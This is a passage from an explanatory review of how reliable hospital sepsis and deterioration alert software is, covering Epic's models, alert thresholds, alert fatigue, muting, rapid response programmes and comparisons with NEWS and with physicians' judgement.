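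Alert thresholds differ a lot between sites. A score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan or Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. Each site had tuned its own copy of the model, and the scores are not probabilities, so a nurse who changes hospitals can't assume that a 30 means the same thing at the new one.

The new model also depends much less on clinicians having acted first. When Wong and colleagues kept only the scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03, depending on the site. In the same kind of analysis, the first model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Among the cases the new model caught, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order. A low score from this model is therefore still some evidence about the patient, even if nobody has placed one of these orders yet.

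At Mass General Brigham, AUROC dropped to 0.75 when only scores from before the first lactate order were counted, but this may overstate how much the model depends on clinicians. Removing scores from after the first blood culture or antibiotic order made no difference there under Sepsis-3. In the lactate analysis, a measure that reflects how often high scores are right rose as AUROC fell. Together, these changes suggest that the analysis left a sicker group of patients, among whom identifying sepsis would be harder with any model.

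Two problems with the four-site study affect how much a missing alert should reassure clinicians. First, Sepsis-3 counts only patients who eventually got cultures and antibiotics. If a septic patient died without anyone suspecting an infection, the study would have recorded the absence of an alert as correct. Second, the alerts were live, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that make the patient count as a case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the measured accuracy, although the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch to the new model. At Mass General Brigham, where staff could not see the scores, the overall AUROC was still 0.89, so live alerts probably don't explain most of the improvement.

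Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) calculated a much lower figure of 0.65 in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* by pooling outside tests of Epic's sepsis model, but all of those tests used the first version. Epic made much the same objection in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

### The next four hours

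A nurse usually wants to know whether the patient will get worse soon. The likelihood ratios of 0.42 to 0.48, calculated over a whole stay, would lower an estimated risk of 30% to between 15% and 17%, but they also credit the model for alerts that have not yet appeared.

Suppose a patient's score first crosses the threshold one hour before the patient meets the criteria for sepsis, and stays above it. In the whole-stay count, the model caught this case. But the model produces a score every 15 minutes, so only four of its 16 scores in the four hours before the patient met the criteria were above the threshold. Judged score by score, its sensitivity for this patient was 25%. A nurse who looked at the screen at a random moment in those four hours would have had a 75% chance of seeing no alert.

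When Wong and colleagues judged every score this way, with the same thresholds, sensitivity for sepsis within four hours was 25% to 44%. The likelihood ratios for no alert are therefore 0.58 to 0.78, which would lower a nurse's 30% estimate of the chance of sepsis only to between 20% and 25%. The ratios are nearly the same for a 12-hour window, 0.61 to 0.81, so the result doesn't depend much on how soon the nurse expects sepsis.

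The ward nurse should probably use the less reassuring end of that range. Only 39% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department at Michigan, which had the weakest results, compared with 72% at Emory, which had the best four-hour ratio. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at finding infections patients arrive with than those that develop in hospital, which tend to be more complicated. Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern for sepsis within eight hours, with an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Nearly everyone in intensive care has abnormal readings, which makes the patient with sepsis harder for a model to pick out.

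### No score without a blood count

The model is least reliable when a patient has just arrived. Epic found that scores in the first hour varied too much if there was no result yet from a complete blood count, a routine test that includes the white cells, and it recommends discarding them. Wong and colleagues followed this advice by excluding patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and had no blood count. This removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory, 15.4% in Oregon, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% at Michigan.

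The system had no usable prediction for those patients. The absence of an alert in that hour therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a clinician's 30% estimate of the chance of sepsis should stay at 30%. If the excluded cases count as misses, the model flagged between 42% and 54% of all sepsis cases at the four sites, rather than 60%.

It is debatable whether patients who meet the criteria within an hour of arriving should count, because they are already ill and no model could have given much warning. But a triage nurse who sees no alert may not know that this is less reassuring in the first hour than in the second. The nurse can shorten this early period by sending blood for testing sooner.

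### Three definitions of the same illness

How often the model misses sepsis also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues scored 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham between March and August 2024 and checked the same scores against three definitions. Medicare's definition, which American hospitals use for quality reporting, requires at least two signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast pulse, together with organ dysfunction. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) definition, designed for tracking sepsis across the country, requires a culture, sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction.

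| Definition | Cases | AUROC, all visits | AUROC, patients admitted from the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Medicare | 2,366 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| CDC | 3,881 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

The model did best on Medicare's definition, although it was trained using Sepsis-3. It did worst on the CDC's, possibly because that definition places the onset earliest, at a median of 1.7 hours after arrival, which leaves little time for a warning. Hospital staff can learn little from one of these figures unless they know which definition it uses.

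The difference between the two AUROC columns matters more for a ward nurse. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and a model can easily give a low score to someone with a sprained wrist. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC drops from 0.89 for all visits to 0.75 for admitted patients. Easy cases may also have improved the results from Emory and MetroHealth, where half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours.

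### Lowering the threshold

A hospital that worries about missed cases can lower the threshold. Figures from Mass General Brigham allow a rough comparison of two thresholds for the same model, using the Sepsis-3 definition. The comparison is per 10,000 visits, 294 of which involve sepsis. The lower threshold is a score of 9, which Dutta and colleagues identified as the best balance of sensitivity and specificity. The higher threshold is whichever score gives 60% sensitivity. They report a positive predictive value of 20% there, and the other figures for that threshold follow from it.

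| Per 10,000 visits | Alert at 9 or above | Alert at the 60% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with an alert | 2,120 | 880 |
| Sepsis cases caught | 242 | 176 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 52 | 118 |
| False alarms | 1,878 | 704 |
| Likelihood ratio of silence | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| What a 30% concern becomes | 9% | 16% |

The lower threshold catches 66 more cases and adds 1,174 false alarms, or about 18 for each extra case. It also makes the absence of an alert more informative, because a fifth of all visits now trigger one and the remaining patients are less likely to have sepsis than those without an alert at the higher threshold.

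Even a low threshold helps less on the ward. For patients admitted from the emergency department, the best-balanced threshold was a score of 18, which flagged 36% of them and still missed 31% of the sepsis cases. The likelihood ratio for no alert is 0.45, so if a clinician estimates a 30% chance of sepsis, the absence of an alert lowers it to 16%, the same as at the stricter threshold for all visits.

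Whether it is worth accepting 18 false alarms to catch one more case depends on what staff do about an alert. About 5% of the extra alerts are true. In the first section's invented example, a bedside review was worthwhile above a risk of 5%, so by that standard each extra alert would only just justify a review. It would not justify giving antibiotics to every flagged patient. Using a formal method, Dutta and colleagues similarly found that the model's benefits outweighed its harms only where false positives do little damage. They also found that its positive predictive value never exceeded 50%, even at scores that few patients had.

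This calculation treats every alert separately. It assumes that a doctor gives the twentieth alert of a shift the same attention as the first.

### Alert fatigue

The number of alerts makes that doubtful. For sepsis within the next 12 hours, Wong and colleagues estimate that a hospital would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case. Sepsis alerts also compete for clinicians' attention with every other pop-up in the record. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) cites a large academic health system where inpatient pop-ups appeared 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or just under five seconds each. It also cites studies in which clinicians ignored as many as 96% of alerts.

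The number of alerts can rise even if no one changes the alert threshold. EHRIntelligence reported that alerts from Epic's first sepsis model increased by 43% when COVID-19 arrived. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* adds that the number of patients was falling at the time.

The usual measures can understate this burden because they count each patient once. Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, compared a new model for a children's intensive care unit with the unit's existing warning tool, at settings that caught the same share of events. Counted once per admission, the existing tool produced 1.6 times as many alerts for each true one as the new model did, but it produced more than three times as many alerts per patient per day, a measure that includes repeats.

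It is harder to show that alert volume itself changes how clinicians respond. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports that each additional alert during a visit was associated with a drop of roughly half in the odds that the clinician would act on the alert under study. That alert suggested reducing diabetes drugs in older people, mostly outpatients, and clinicians acted on it in only 54 of nearly 40,000 visits. Visits with many alerts are also likely to involve complicated patients, so the clinicians might have declined anyway.

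*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* likewise found that overrides became more likely with each additional alert. Some of those alerts were for patients who had already taken the drug without trouble, so overriding them was reasonable. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes more generally that an override isn't proof of alert fatigue, since the clinician may have had a good reason.

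Surveys give more direct evidence of inattention. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 81% of the doctors felt overwhelmed by the number of alerts and 55% admitted dismissing them unread, although 76% also called them helpful. Their hospital then removed about 13,000 less important alerts a month, and prescribing did not measurably change. The removed alerts apparently had little effect, but there was also no sign that doctors responded better to the rest.

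The evidence most relevant to deterioration alerts comes from wearable monitors. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerting, and the effects were mainly negative in 30. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have indicated a real decline, and in some hospitals they switched alarms off.

Khan and Schnipper's interviews with 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston suggest why hospitals keep such sensitive settings. A member of a committee that approves alerts said the prevailing attitude was that "over alerting is better than under alerting". Someone from the information systems team thought that an alert which clinicians accept 20% of the time was doing very well. The clinicians saw it differently, and one said of the sepsis alert, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it". Yet they also said that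 an alert for something as dangerous as sepsis should be sensitive, even if it is often wrong. Only a few of the roughly 444 clinicians first emailed agreed to take part, so people with strong feelings about alerts may be over-represented.

Some clinicians respond by disregarding alerts altogether. One hospital worker in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* felt no fatigue because the alerts were too poor to rely on. That is a bad result for an alert system, but such a person is at least unlikely to take comfort from a missing alert. (How false alarms and misses affect trust is a matter for the later section on an experiment with clinicians.)

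None of this shows whether the alerts help patients. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* reports that after one health system made Epic's sepsis scores visible to staff in August 2024, 1.21% of inpatients died, compared with an expected 1.82%. Antibiotic use also fell. It is hard to credit a sepsis alert with a one-third drop in all hospital deaths, because sepsis contributes to only about a third of those deaths. The study compared a period of only four months with an earlier one, so a change in the patients probably accounts for part of the difference.

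### Muting, and the alert that never appears

Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeated alerts. In their simulation, an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the remaining alerts were no more accurate.

At all four of their sites, alerts were most frequent just after admission. Tuttle and colleagues found the same at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston, where 13.6% of scores in the first two hours reached the alert threshold of 25, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. A mute that starts with the first alert therefore often covers the early part of the stay, which is a problem because 72% of the sepsis cases at Tufts began within 12 hours.

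In a hypothetical case, a patient's score reaches 31 at nine in the evening and an alert appears. A doctor examines the patient, finds dehydration, and orders fluids. The score falls, and the system mutes further alerts until five in the morning. At two o'clock the score rises above 25 again, but no alert appears. The mute ends at five and an alert appears, and at six the patient meets the criteria for sepsis. Without the mute, staff would have had four hours' warning instead of one. A nurse who became worried at three would have seen no alert, even though the model already rated the patient as high-risk.

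The nine o'clock alert was false by Tuttle and colleagues' eight-hour standard, because sepsis began nine hours later. They blame early false alarms like this one for the model's worse results under muting.

They measured the effect by evaluating the same scores in three ways. The first was the usual patient-level method, which counts only the last eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis but the whole stay for everyone else. It gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one. This method excludes any false alert that a patient with sepsis set off more than eight hours before onset. Its results also look better because patients without sepsis had short stays, a median of 4.7 hours, which left little time for false alerts.

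The second method starts two hours after admission. Every hour, it takes the highest score from the previous two hours and checks whether sepsis follows within eight hours. It produced the AUROC of 0.62 given earlier, with 24 false alerts for each true one. The third method added the eight-hour mute, which lowered the AUROC to 0.53.

The AUROC of 0.62 is well below other score-by-score results for the same model. Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for an eight-hour window, and Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.86 for a four-hour one. The most obvious reason is that the Tufts hospitals ran Epic's standard version without tuning it on their own patients, and Tuttle and colleagues expect tuning to improve it. Their method is probably also stricter. They calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, so giving higher scores in the early hours, when most sepsis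 begins, did not improve the model's result. None of these studies repeated the muting test on a tuned version, which would start fewer unhelpful mutes if it produced fewer early false alarms.

The further fall to 0.53 also depends on what counts as a success. If an alert at nine leads a doctor to start treatment, muting the alert at eleven does no harm, but an analysis that treats each muted hour as a low score would count it as an error. *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden* (2021) argues that counting right and wrong predictions is not a fair way to judge muting, because a repeated alert about the same event is worth less than the first. According to the paper, muting can often make alerts more precise without missing any events.

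Mehta and colleagues got a much better result with a more generous count, which treated an event as caught if any alert had appeared in the previous 24 hours. With a 12-hour mute, their model caught 80% of events and produced about ten alerts per 12-hour shift in a 100-bed unit. The median alert came ten hours before the event. By the time of the event, most of the mute would have passed, and the nurse at the bedside might not be the one who saw the alert.

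Developers who choose a mute's length by overall score may favour long mutes. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) compared mutes of 2, 4, 6 and 12 hours for simple threshold alarms in intensive care, scoring each on a combination of the share of alerts that were correct and the share of events caught. The score rose with each longer mute, from 10.5% at 2 hours to 34.3% at 12 hours.

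Other designs mute alerts for less time. The system in *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019), also for intensive care, mutes them for 30 minutes and can resume them sooner if the patient has a circulatory failure and recovers. On an ordinary ward, such a short mute would bring back many of the repeat alerts that staff wanted to avoid. But Epic's model still produces a score every 15 minutes while alerts are muted. Where the record displays that score and the time of the last alert, a worried nurse can see within seconds whether there is no alert because the patient's score is low or because someone has already dismissed a warning.

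## Automatic calls to rapid response teams: who benefits

Hospitals put up with false alarms because staff miss deteriorating patients too. Schein and colleagues found in 1990 that 84% of patients who had a cardiac arrest in hospital had shown observable decline in the eight hours before it, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026). The 1990 study looked back from the arrests, so it can't show how many patients with the same signs recovered anyway. But noticing decline late is dangerous. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, cites an estimate that only about 22% of people whose heart stops in hospital live to go home.

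Staff may not be discussing a patient at all in the hours before an emergency. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* examined pager messages that care teams sent between 2018 and 2021. Of 5,114 stays with a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest, 54% had no new message in the six hours before the event and 13% had none in the previous 24 hours. The 54% is only a rough guide to the share of patients nobody was worried about, because a nurse can raise a concern in person without paging anyone, and about half of the events were rapid response calls, which somebody had to make.

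Software can check every patient every 15 minutes, which no nurse can do. Suppose, for illustration, that staff notice 70% of deteriorating patients in time and the software flags 60%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 12% of these patients (30% of 40%), whereas staff alone would miss 30%. But that gain depends on staff responding to either signal. If they acted only when they were worried and the software had also flagged the patient, they would catch 42% (70% of 60%), and the hospital would be better off without the software. In practice the misses overlap, which shrinks both the gain and the loss.

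### A text message to the team

RWJBarnabas Health, a group of hospitals in New Jersey, set up the Epic Deterioration Index to call rapid response teams without waiting for ward staff. The index runs from 0 to 100 and draws on 31 items in the record, including vital signs, blood results, nursing assessments and age. After adjusting it for oversensitivity, the group marked low scores green, scores from about 30 yellow, and scores from 60 red. A red score sends the rapid response team a text message with the main reason for the alert. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the group chose to alert the team instead of the bedside nurse or the patient's own doctor to spare nurses and doctors extra work and avoid delays. A pilot began at one hospital in May 2023, three more hospitals tested the system later that year, and it went live across the group in March 2024.

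Thomas Nahass, Joseph Hanna and colleagues published the results in the journal NEJM AI in July 2026. They compared outcomes before and after the rollout for 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. Pennic (2026) gives the high-risk threshold as a score above 60 in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*.

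| High-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Stays with a rapid response call | 25.3% | 37.5% |

The odds of death were 18% lower in the programme group after adjustment for differences in risk between the two groups. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. If the programme caused the whole difference in deaths, it saved one life for every 20 or 30 patients it reached, which few changes to hospital care achieve.

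Pennic treats the steady number of transfers as proof that early bedside care prevents unnecessary ones. The steady number could also mean that the extra calls led to some transfers and prevented about as many others. Andy Anderson, the group's chief medical officer and a co-author, told Southwick that the alerts helped get patients into intensive care sooner (*Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker*, 2026). Earlier transfers are compatible with an unchanged total, but his account suggests a different way of saving lives from the one Pennic describes.

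### What else changed at the same time

In the raw figures, the odds of death fell by 24%. Adjustment removed about a quarter of that effect, probably because patients in the later period were at somewhat lower risk to begin with. Applying the adjusted reduction to the original death rate of 23.1% gives about 19.8%, or one fewer death for every 30 high-risk patients. Adjustment can only correct for factors in the researchers' data, and no before-and-after study can rule out that the rest of the difference comes from better treatments, a milder winter or a change in which patients the hospitals admitted.

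The response teams also changed. Anderson told Southwick that the project showed the need to organise them in a standard way and to have a full team available at all hours. A hospital that made only these changes might also see fewer deaths. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) credits a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and the automatic messages, and the study cannot separate their effects.

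The number of calls is another reason to doubt that the messages caused the whole improvement. For every 100 high-risk stays, about 12 more had a rapid response call after the rollout, and there were three to five fewer deaths. If the extra calls explained the whole improvement, every third or fourth one would have saved a life. That seems too large an effect for a bedside visit, even to patients this ill. But an alert may also have changed a patient's care without leading to a formal call, which would make the figure less surprising.

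Comparing "high-risk patients" at two different times poses a subtler problem, because the index partly depends on what staff record. If training leads nurses to assess patients more often, the software may catch brief spikes above 60 that it would previously have missed. The high-risk group then gains some patients who were never very ill, and its death rate falls even if no deaths were prevented. The bias could also go the other way, because if staff respond early to a yellow score, some patients never reach 60 and those who do are sicker on average. The number of high-risk patients per 1,000 admissions in each period would help to show which happened.

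The New Jersey result is still plausible. A high score there sent a message to people whose job was to respond, and there is good reason to think the way a hospital responds matters as much as the score. DIHI reports that an automated alert based on NEWS failed to reduce deaths or unplanned intensive care transfers at Duke. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) describes a trial in which emergency doctors received an accurate machine-learning score (AUROC 0.84) but changed the treatment plan for one of 644 patients.

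### Kaiser Permanente and TREWS

Two earlier studies had stronger or at least different comparison groups. Kaiser Permanente, a health system in California, built the Advance Alert Monitor, the hourly score mentioned in the first section. Remote nurses review the alerts before phoning a rapid response nurse at the hospital, so ward staff never see most of the false alerts.

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar and colleagues, 2020) compared patients at 19 hospitals that adopted the system at different times. Before a hospital started, the software calculated scores but nobody acted on them, so the researchers could compare patients who reached the same threshold with and without a response. After adjustment, the risk of death within 30 days of the alert was 16% lower with the programme (15,487 stays) than without it (28,462 stays). Because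 some hospitals were using the system while others were waiting, a general improvement in hospital care is less likely to explain the difference than in New Jersey. However, the order of adoption was not random, and the programme included remote nurses and a standard response as well as the score.

TREWS, a sepsis system developed at Johns Hopkins University, asks a doctor or other senior clinician to review each alert and confirm or dismiss it. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams and colleagues, 2022) followed its use at five hospitals, where it monitored 590,736 patients. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before anyone had given antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did, a relative reduction of 18.7% after adjustment.

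Every patient in that comparison had an alert, so it shows what happened when clinicians confirmed the alert quickly, not what happens when a hospital installs TREWS. Clinicians probably confirm an alert sooner when sepsis looks obvious or the ward is well staffed, and either could affect survival. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were but could not assign clinicians to respond quickly or slowly.

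Suchi Saria, who led the work on TREWS, also founded and runs Bayesian Health, a company in this field. In NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *Dr. Suchi Saria on Building AI That Changes Care*, Saria says that doing well on old records is only a starting point for a model, and that whether it helps anyone depends on its use by doctors and its place in their work. The TREWS result supports that view, since the patients who did better were those whose doctors responded.

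### The patients below the threshold

A nurse worried about a patient without an alert needs to know how such patients fare once a hospital starts relying on alerts. Nahass and colleagues evaluated outcomes only among high-risk patients, so their study can't show whether patients whose scores stayed below 60 did better, worse or the same after the rollout.

Earlier, six months after the rollout across the group, RWJBarnabas told Becker's Hospital Review that inpatient mortality had fallen by 15%, which it equated to about 100 lives. If 100 deaths are 15% of the total, the hospitals would have expected about 670 deaths in that time. That seems low for all the inpatients of 12 hospitals, so the figure may cover a narrower group. Even a figure for all inpatients would not separate patients with alerts from those without.

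Kaiser's main result, a 16% reduction, does not apply to the 92% of stays in the study (about 505,000 of 548,838) that never reached the alert threshold. The main TREWS comparison also leaves out the patients with sepsis whom the system missed. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*, found that TREWS flagged 82% of 9,805 sepsis cases at the same hospitals. A clinician's own suspicion mattered most in the other 18%, roughly 1,800 cases.

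These programmes might also help patients who never trigger an alert, because a response team that is fully staffed at night can come when a nurse phones. But responding to alerts could leave the team less time for these patients. In New Jersey, the share of high-risk stays with a rapid response call rose by almost half. Ward staff might also wait longer before phoning if they assume that the software would already have called the team. The obvious check would be to compare deaths among patients without alerts before and after the rollout. If those deaths fell as much as deaths among high-risk patients, the alerts would be a less convincing explanation for the improvement, although the hospital as a whole would look better.

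One study does use patients without an alert as its comparison group. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) covered 9,938 patients at one academic hospital, where a high Epic index prompted nurses and doctors to review the patient together. It used regression discontinuity, which relies on patients just above and just below the alert threshold being nearly the same. Researchers estimate how outcomes change as the score rises on each side of the threshold, then check for a jump at the threshold. If the alert is the only thing that changes there, it is the likely cause of any jump.

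The share of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert. A patient who worries a nurse but narrowly misses the threshold may be as ill as one who crosses it, and may lose a substantial benefit because nobody reviews them. The result does not extend to patients with much lower scores. It also can't show whether the alert helped patients above the threshold or drew attention away from those below it, because either would produce a gap.

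That outcome is hard to compare with New Jersey's because this study counted a rapid response call as a bad result, whereas RWJBarnabas wanted more of them. A joint review by a nurse and a doctor might make a formal call unnecessary without changing how ill the patient becomes, and this may explain some of the 10.4 points.

Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients on four units in New York. Staff received alerts for one group of patients, while for the other group the software created alerts but did not send them. This design could also test more directly whether the system affects patients it never flags, by comparing those patients across the two groups. The hospital did not assign patients at random, so the groups could have differed from the start. The CONCERN trial of a warning system based on nurses' records dealt with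 that problem better by randomising whole wards.

A nurse who hears nothing from the New Jersey alert system cannot assume that the patient's score is low. The red alert goes to the response team, and the nurse may not be on the list. A patient with a score of 59 also triggers no automatic call, even if the score was 20 that morning. RWJBarnabas is now working on alerts for scores that rise quickly, which would catch some of these patients.

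The software also holds back a red alert if the patient has had a rapid response call or a sepsis alert in the past six hours, or is already receiving intensive or comfort care. Suppose a doctor dismisses a sepsis alert at midnight and the patient starts bleeding internally at 3 a.m. Even if the index passes 60, the team won't get a call until 6 a.m. unless a nurse makes one.

### Which score the hospital bought

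Hospitals that use different scores can assess the same patient differently. Edelson and colleagues compared three commercial AI scores with three simple ones on the same patients at Yale New Haven Health. The AI scores were eCART, the Epic Deterioration Index and the Rothman Index, which draws on nursing assessments as well as vital signs and blood tests. The simple ones were NEWS, its successor NEWS2 and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). To make the comparison fair, the researchers set each high-risk threshold to match the specificity of a NEWS total of 7.

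| Score | Type | AUROC | Median warning at the high-risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | AI | 0.895 | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | Points | 0.831 | 6 hours |
| NEWS | Points | 0.829 | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | AI | 0.828 | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | AI | 0.808 | 1 hour |
| MEWS | Points | 0.757 | 5 hours |

NEWS is free and a nurse can work it out on paper, yet it did better than two of the three AI scores. Its lead over the Rothman Index in AUROC was too small to matter, but it gave much more warning. It beat Epic's index more clearly. The third AI score, eCART, did best overall. At the matched threshold, 23.3% of eCART's high-risk alerts were right, compared with 14.5% of Epic's. Whether a score uses AI is therefore a poor guide to whether a missing alert should reassure anyone.

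The choice of warning system affects how much the absence of a high-risk alert should reassure a worried clinician. Using the whole-stay likelihood ratios in the first section, a clinician's initial risk estimate of 30% would fall to 10% if eCART gave no such alert, 14% with NEWS and 18% with Epic's index. If a transfer to intensive care is worthwhile only above 15%, the same patient would qualify at a hospital with Epic's index but not at one with NEWS. All three figures overstate how reassuring the absence of an alert is at any one moment, because the ratios cover the whole stay.

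In the Yale comparison, the high-risk threshold for Epic's index was 54. RWJBarnabas sends automatic messages only from 60, so the absence of a message there should reassure clinicians even less. The index ranked fifth of six at Yale, yet it was part of a programme after which deaths fell. These findings are consistent if much of the benefit comes from what the team does for flagged patients. Even when a hospital runs a good programme around a mediocre score, the absence of a message is no better evidence that a patient is stable.

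### Where a better model helps

The Danish study *Complex models, marginal benefits* suggests that better software may be least helpful for patients whom simple scores rate as low-risk. It compared how well NEWS and a machine-learning model predicted death within 24 hours. The model used boosted trees, like Epic's second sepsis model, and added blood tests, age, sex and medical history to the vital signs. Its AUROC was 0.932, compared with 0.902 for NEWS.

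The researchers then asked how much the difference would matter in practice, using a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = (true alerts / patients) − (false alerts / patients) × p / (1 − p)

Here p is the action threshold from the first section, the risk at which a clinician would act. At a threshold of 5%, each false alert subtracts 1/19 of what a true alert adds, so a model gains nothing by finding one more dying patient if it also raises 19 more false alerts.

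Treatment complicates the test, because a high-scoring patient whom doctors save looks like a false alarm. The researchers tried to correct for this with propensity weighting. They estimated how likely each patient was to receive treatment, then gave more weight to untreated patients who resembled the treated ones. The method works only to the extent that the records show why doctors treated some patients and not others.

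The final version appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026 and covered 2,080,765 hospital encounters at 15 Danish hospitals. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) reports the machine-learning model's largest gains over NEWS, in extra correct identifications per 10,000 patients, and the loss from NEWS-Light, a shorter version of NEWS without blood pressure or temperature.

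| Patients | Gain from machine learning | Loss from NEWS-Light |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS 0–4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| NEWS 7 or more | 78.1 | 60.2 |

The model's largest gain across all patients was 1.9 per 10,000. Over five years, this is about 400 more dying patients identified, or five per hospital per year, though identifying them would not always save them.

The gain is small among low-scoring patients partly because few of them die within a day. If five in 10,000 did (an invented figure), even a perfect model could identify at most five more patients, and a gain of 0.9 would be nearly a fifth of that maximum. The study also counted only deaths within 24 hours, so it left out patients who need intensive care the next day and survive, whom a worried nurse may be trying to help. The result suggests that buying a more complex model will rarely prevent a death within 24 hours in a patient whom NEWS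 has missed, but it doesn't show that the model is useless when NEWS is low.

Yesil recommends simple scoring for low-risk patients and complex models for high-risk ones, but the plan relies on NEWS to identify the low-risk patients. The feverish patient in the first section had a total of 4, so the better model would not assess that patient. NEWS-Light would leave out the fever and give a total of 3.

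Shorter checks could still give that nurse more time. The Danish researchers estimate that leaving out blood pressure and temperature would save about three minutes per patient encounter, equal to 98 full-time posts a year, which hospitals could use for direct care. If nurses spent those minutes with patients, they might notice more of what a score leaves out. The researchers call for a randomised trial comparing NEWS-Light with NEWS before hospitals rely on NEWS-Light.

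## Doctors' first impressions compared with sepsis tools

The calculations so far have taken the clinician's estimate as given. If clinicians' impressions are poor, adjusting them for a missing alert won't help much.

*Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (Knack, Scott and colleagues, 2024) is one of the most direct tests of doctors' first impressions. It compared emergency doctors' suspicion of sepsis with five screening tools at a teaching hospital in Minneapolis. (Gestalt here means a doctor's overall impression.) The study covered 2,484 encounters with 59 attending physicians between September 2020 and May 2022. All the patients had gone straight to a four-bed area for the critically ill. The researchers excluded those whose problem was obvious, such as an injury, a stroke or a cardiac arrest.

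Within 15 minutes of a patient's arrival, an observer asked the doctor to mark on a scale from 0 to 100 how likely the patient was to have sepsis. The observer asked again at about 60 minutes. In the end, 275 patients (11%) left hospital with a diagnosis of sepsis.

Four of the tools were simple scores. SIRS counts signs of inflammation, namely an abnormal temperature, pulse, breathing rate or white cell count. SOFA grades six organ systems, and the Sepsis-3 definition uses it to measure worsening organ function. Its short form, qSOFA, uses only breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. MEWS is the older points score from the Yale comparison. The fifth tool was a machine-learning model that the researchers built with LASSO, a type of regression that drops unhelpful inputs by shrinking their weights to zero.

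| | AUROC at 15 minutes | Patients with every item on record |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' suspicion | 0.90 | – |
| LASSO model | 0.84 | – |
| qSOFA | 0.67 | 100% |
| SIRS | 0.67 | 7% |
| SOFA | 0.67 | 2% |
| MEWS | 0.66 | 59% |

The last column, from *Gestalt is better than decision tools for identifying sepsis* (Morgenstern, 2024), shows that three of the simple scores were calculated from incomplete data. This is not a fair test of them as measures of illness, but any real system would face the same gaps 15 minutes after a patient arrives. Missing data also can't fully explain how the scores performed, because qSOFA had complete data and did no better. Using the data available at 60 minutes made little difference to the results.

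The researchers counted a mark of 50 or more as a suspicion of sepsis. By that standard, the doctors had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 84.9% at 15 minutes, and 85.1% and 87.2% at 60 minutes, according to Taming the SRU's *Sniffing out Sepsis*. Of the simple scores, MEWS came closest to the doctors in the number of cases caught, but it had more than 1,000 false positives, according to ERcast's *Sepsis Gestalt Versus Screening Tools*, while the doctors had 333.

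A doctor's mark below 50 has a likelihood ratio of 0.21 (17.5% divided by 84.9%). Over a whole stay, the ratio for no alert from Epic's second sepsis model was 0.42 to 0.48, so a low mark from a doctor in this emergency department was roughly twice as reassuring as no alert from the model elsewhere.

### What a mark of 30 meant

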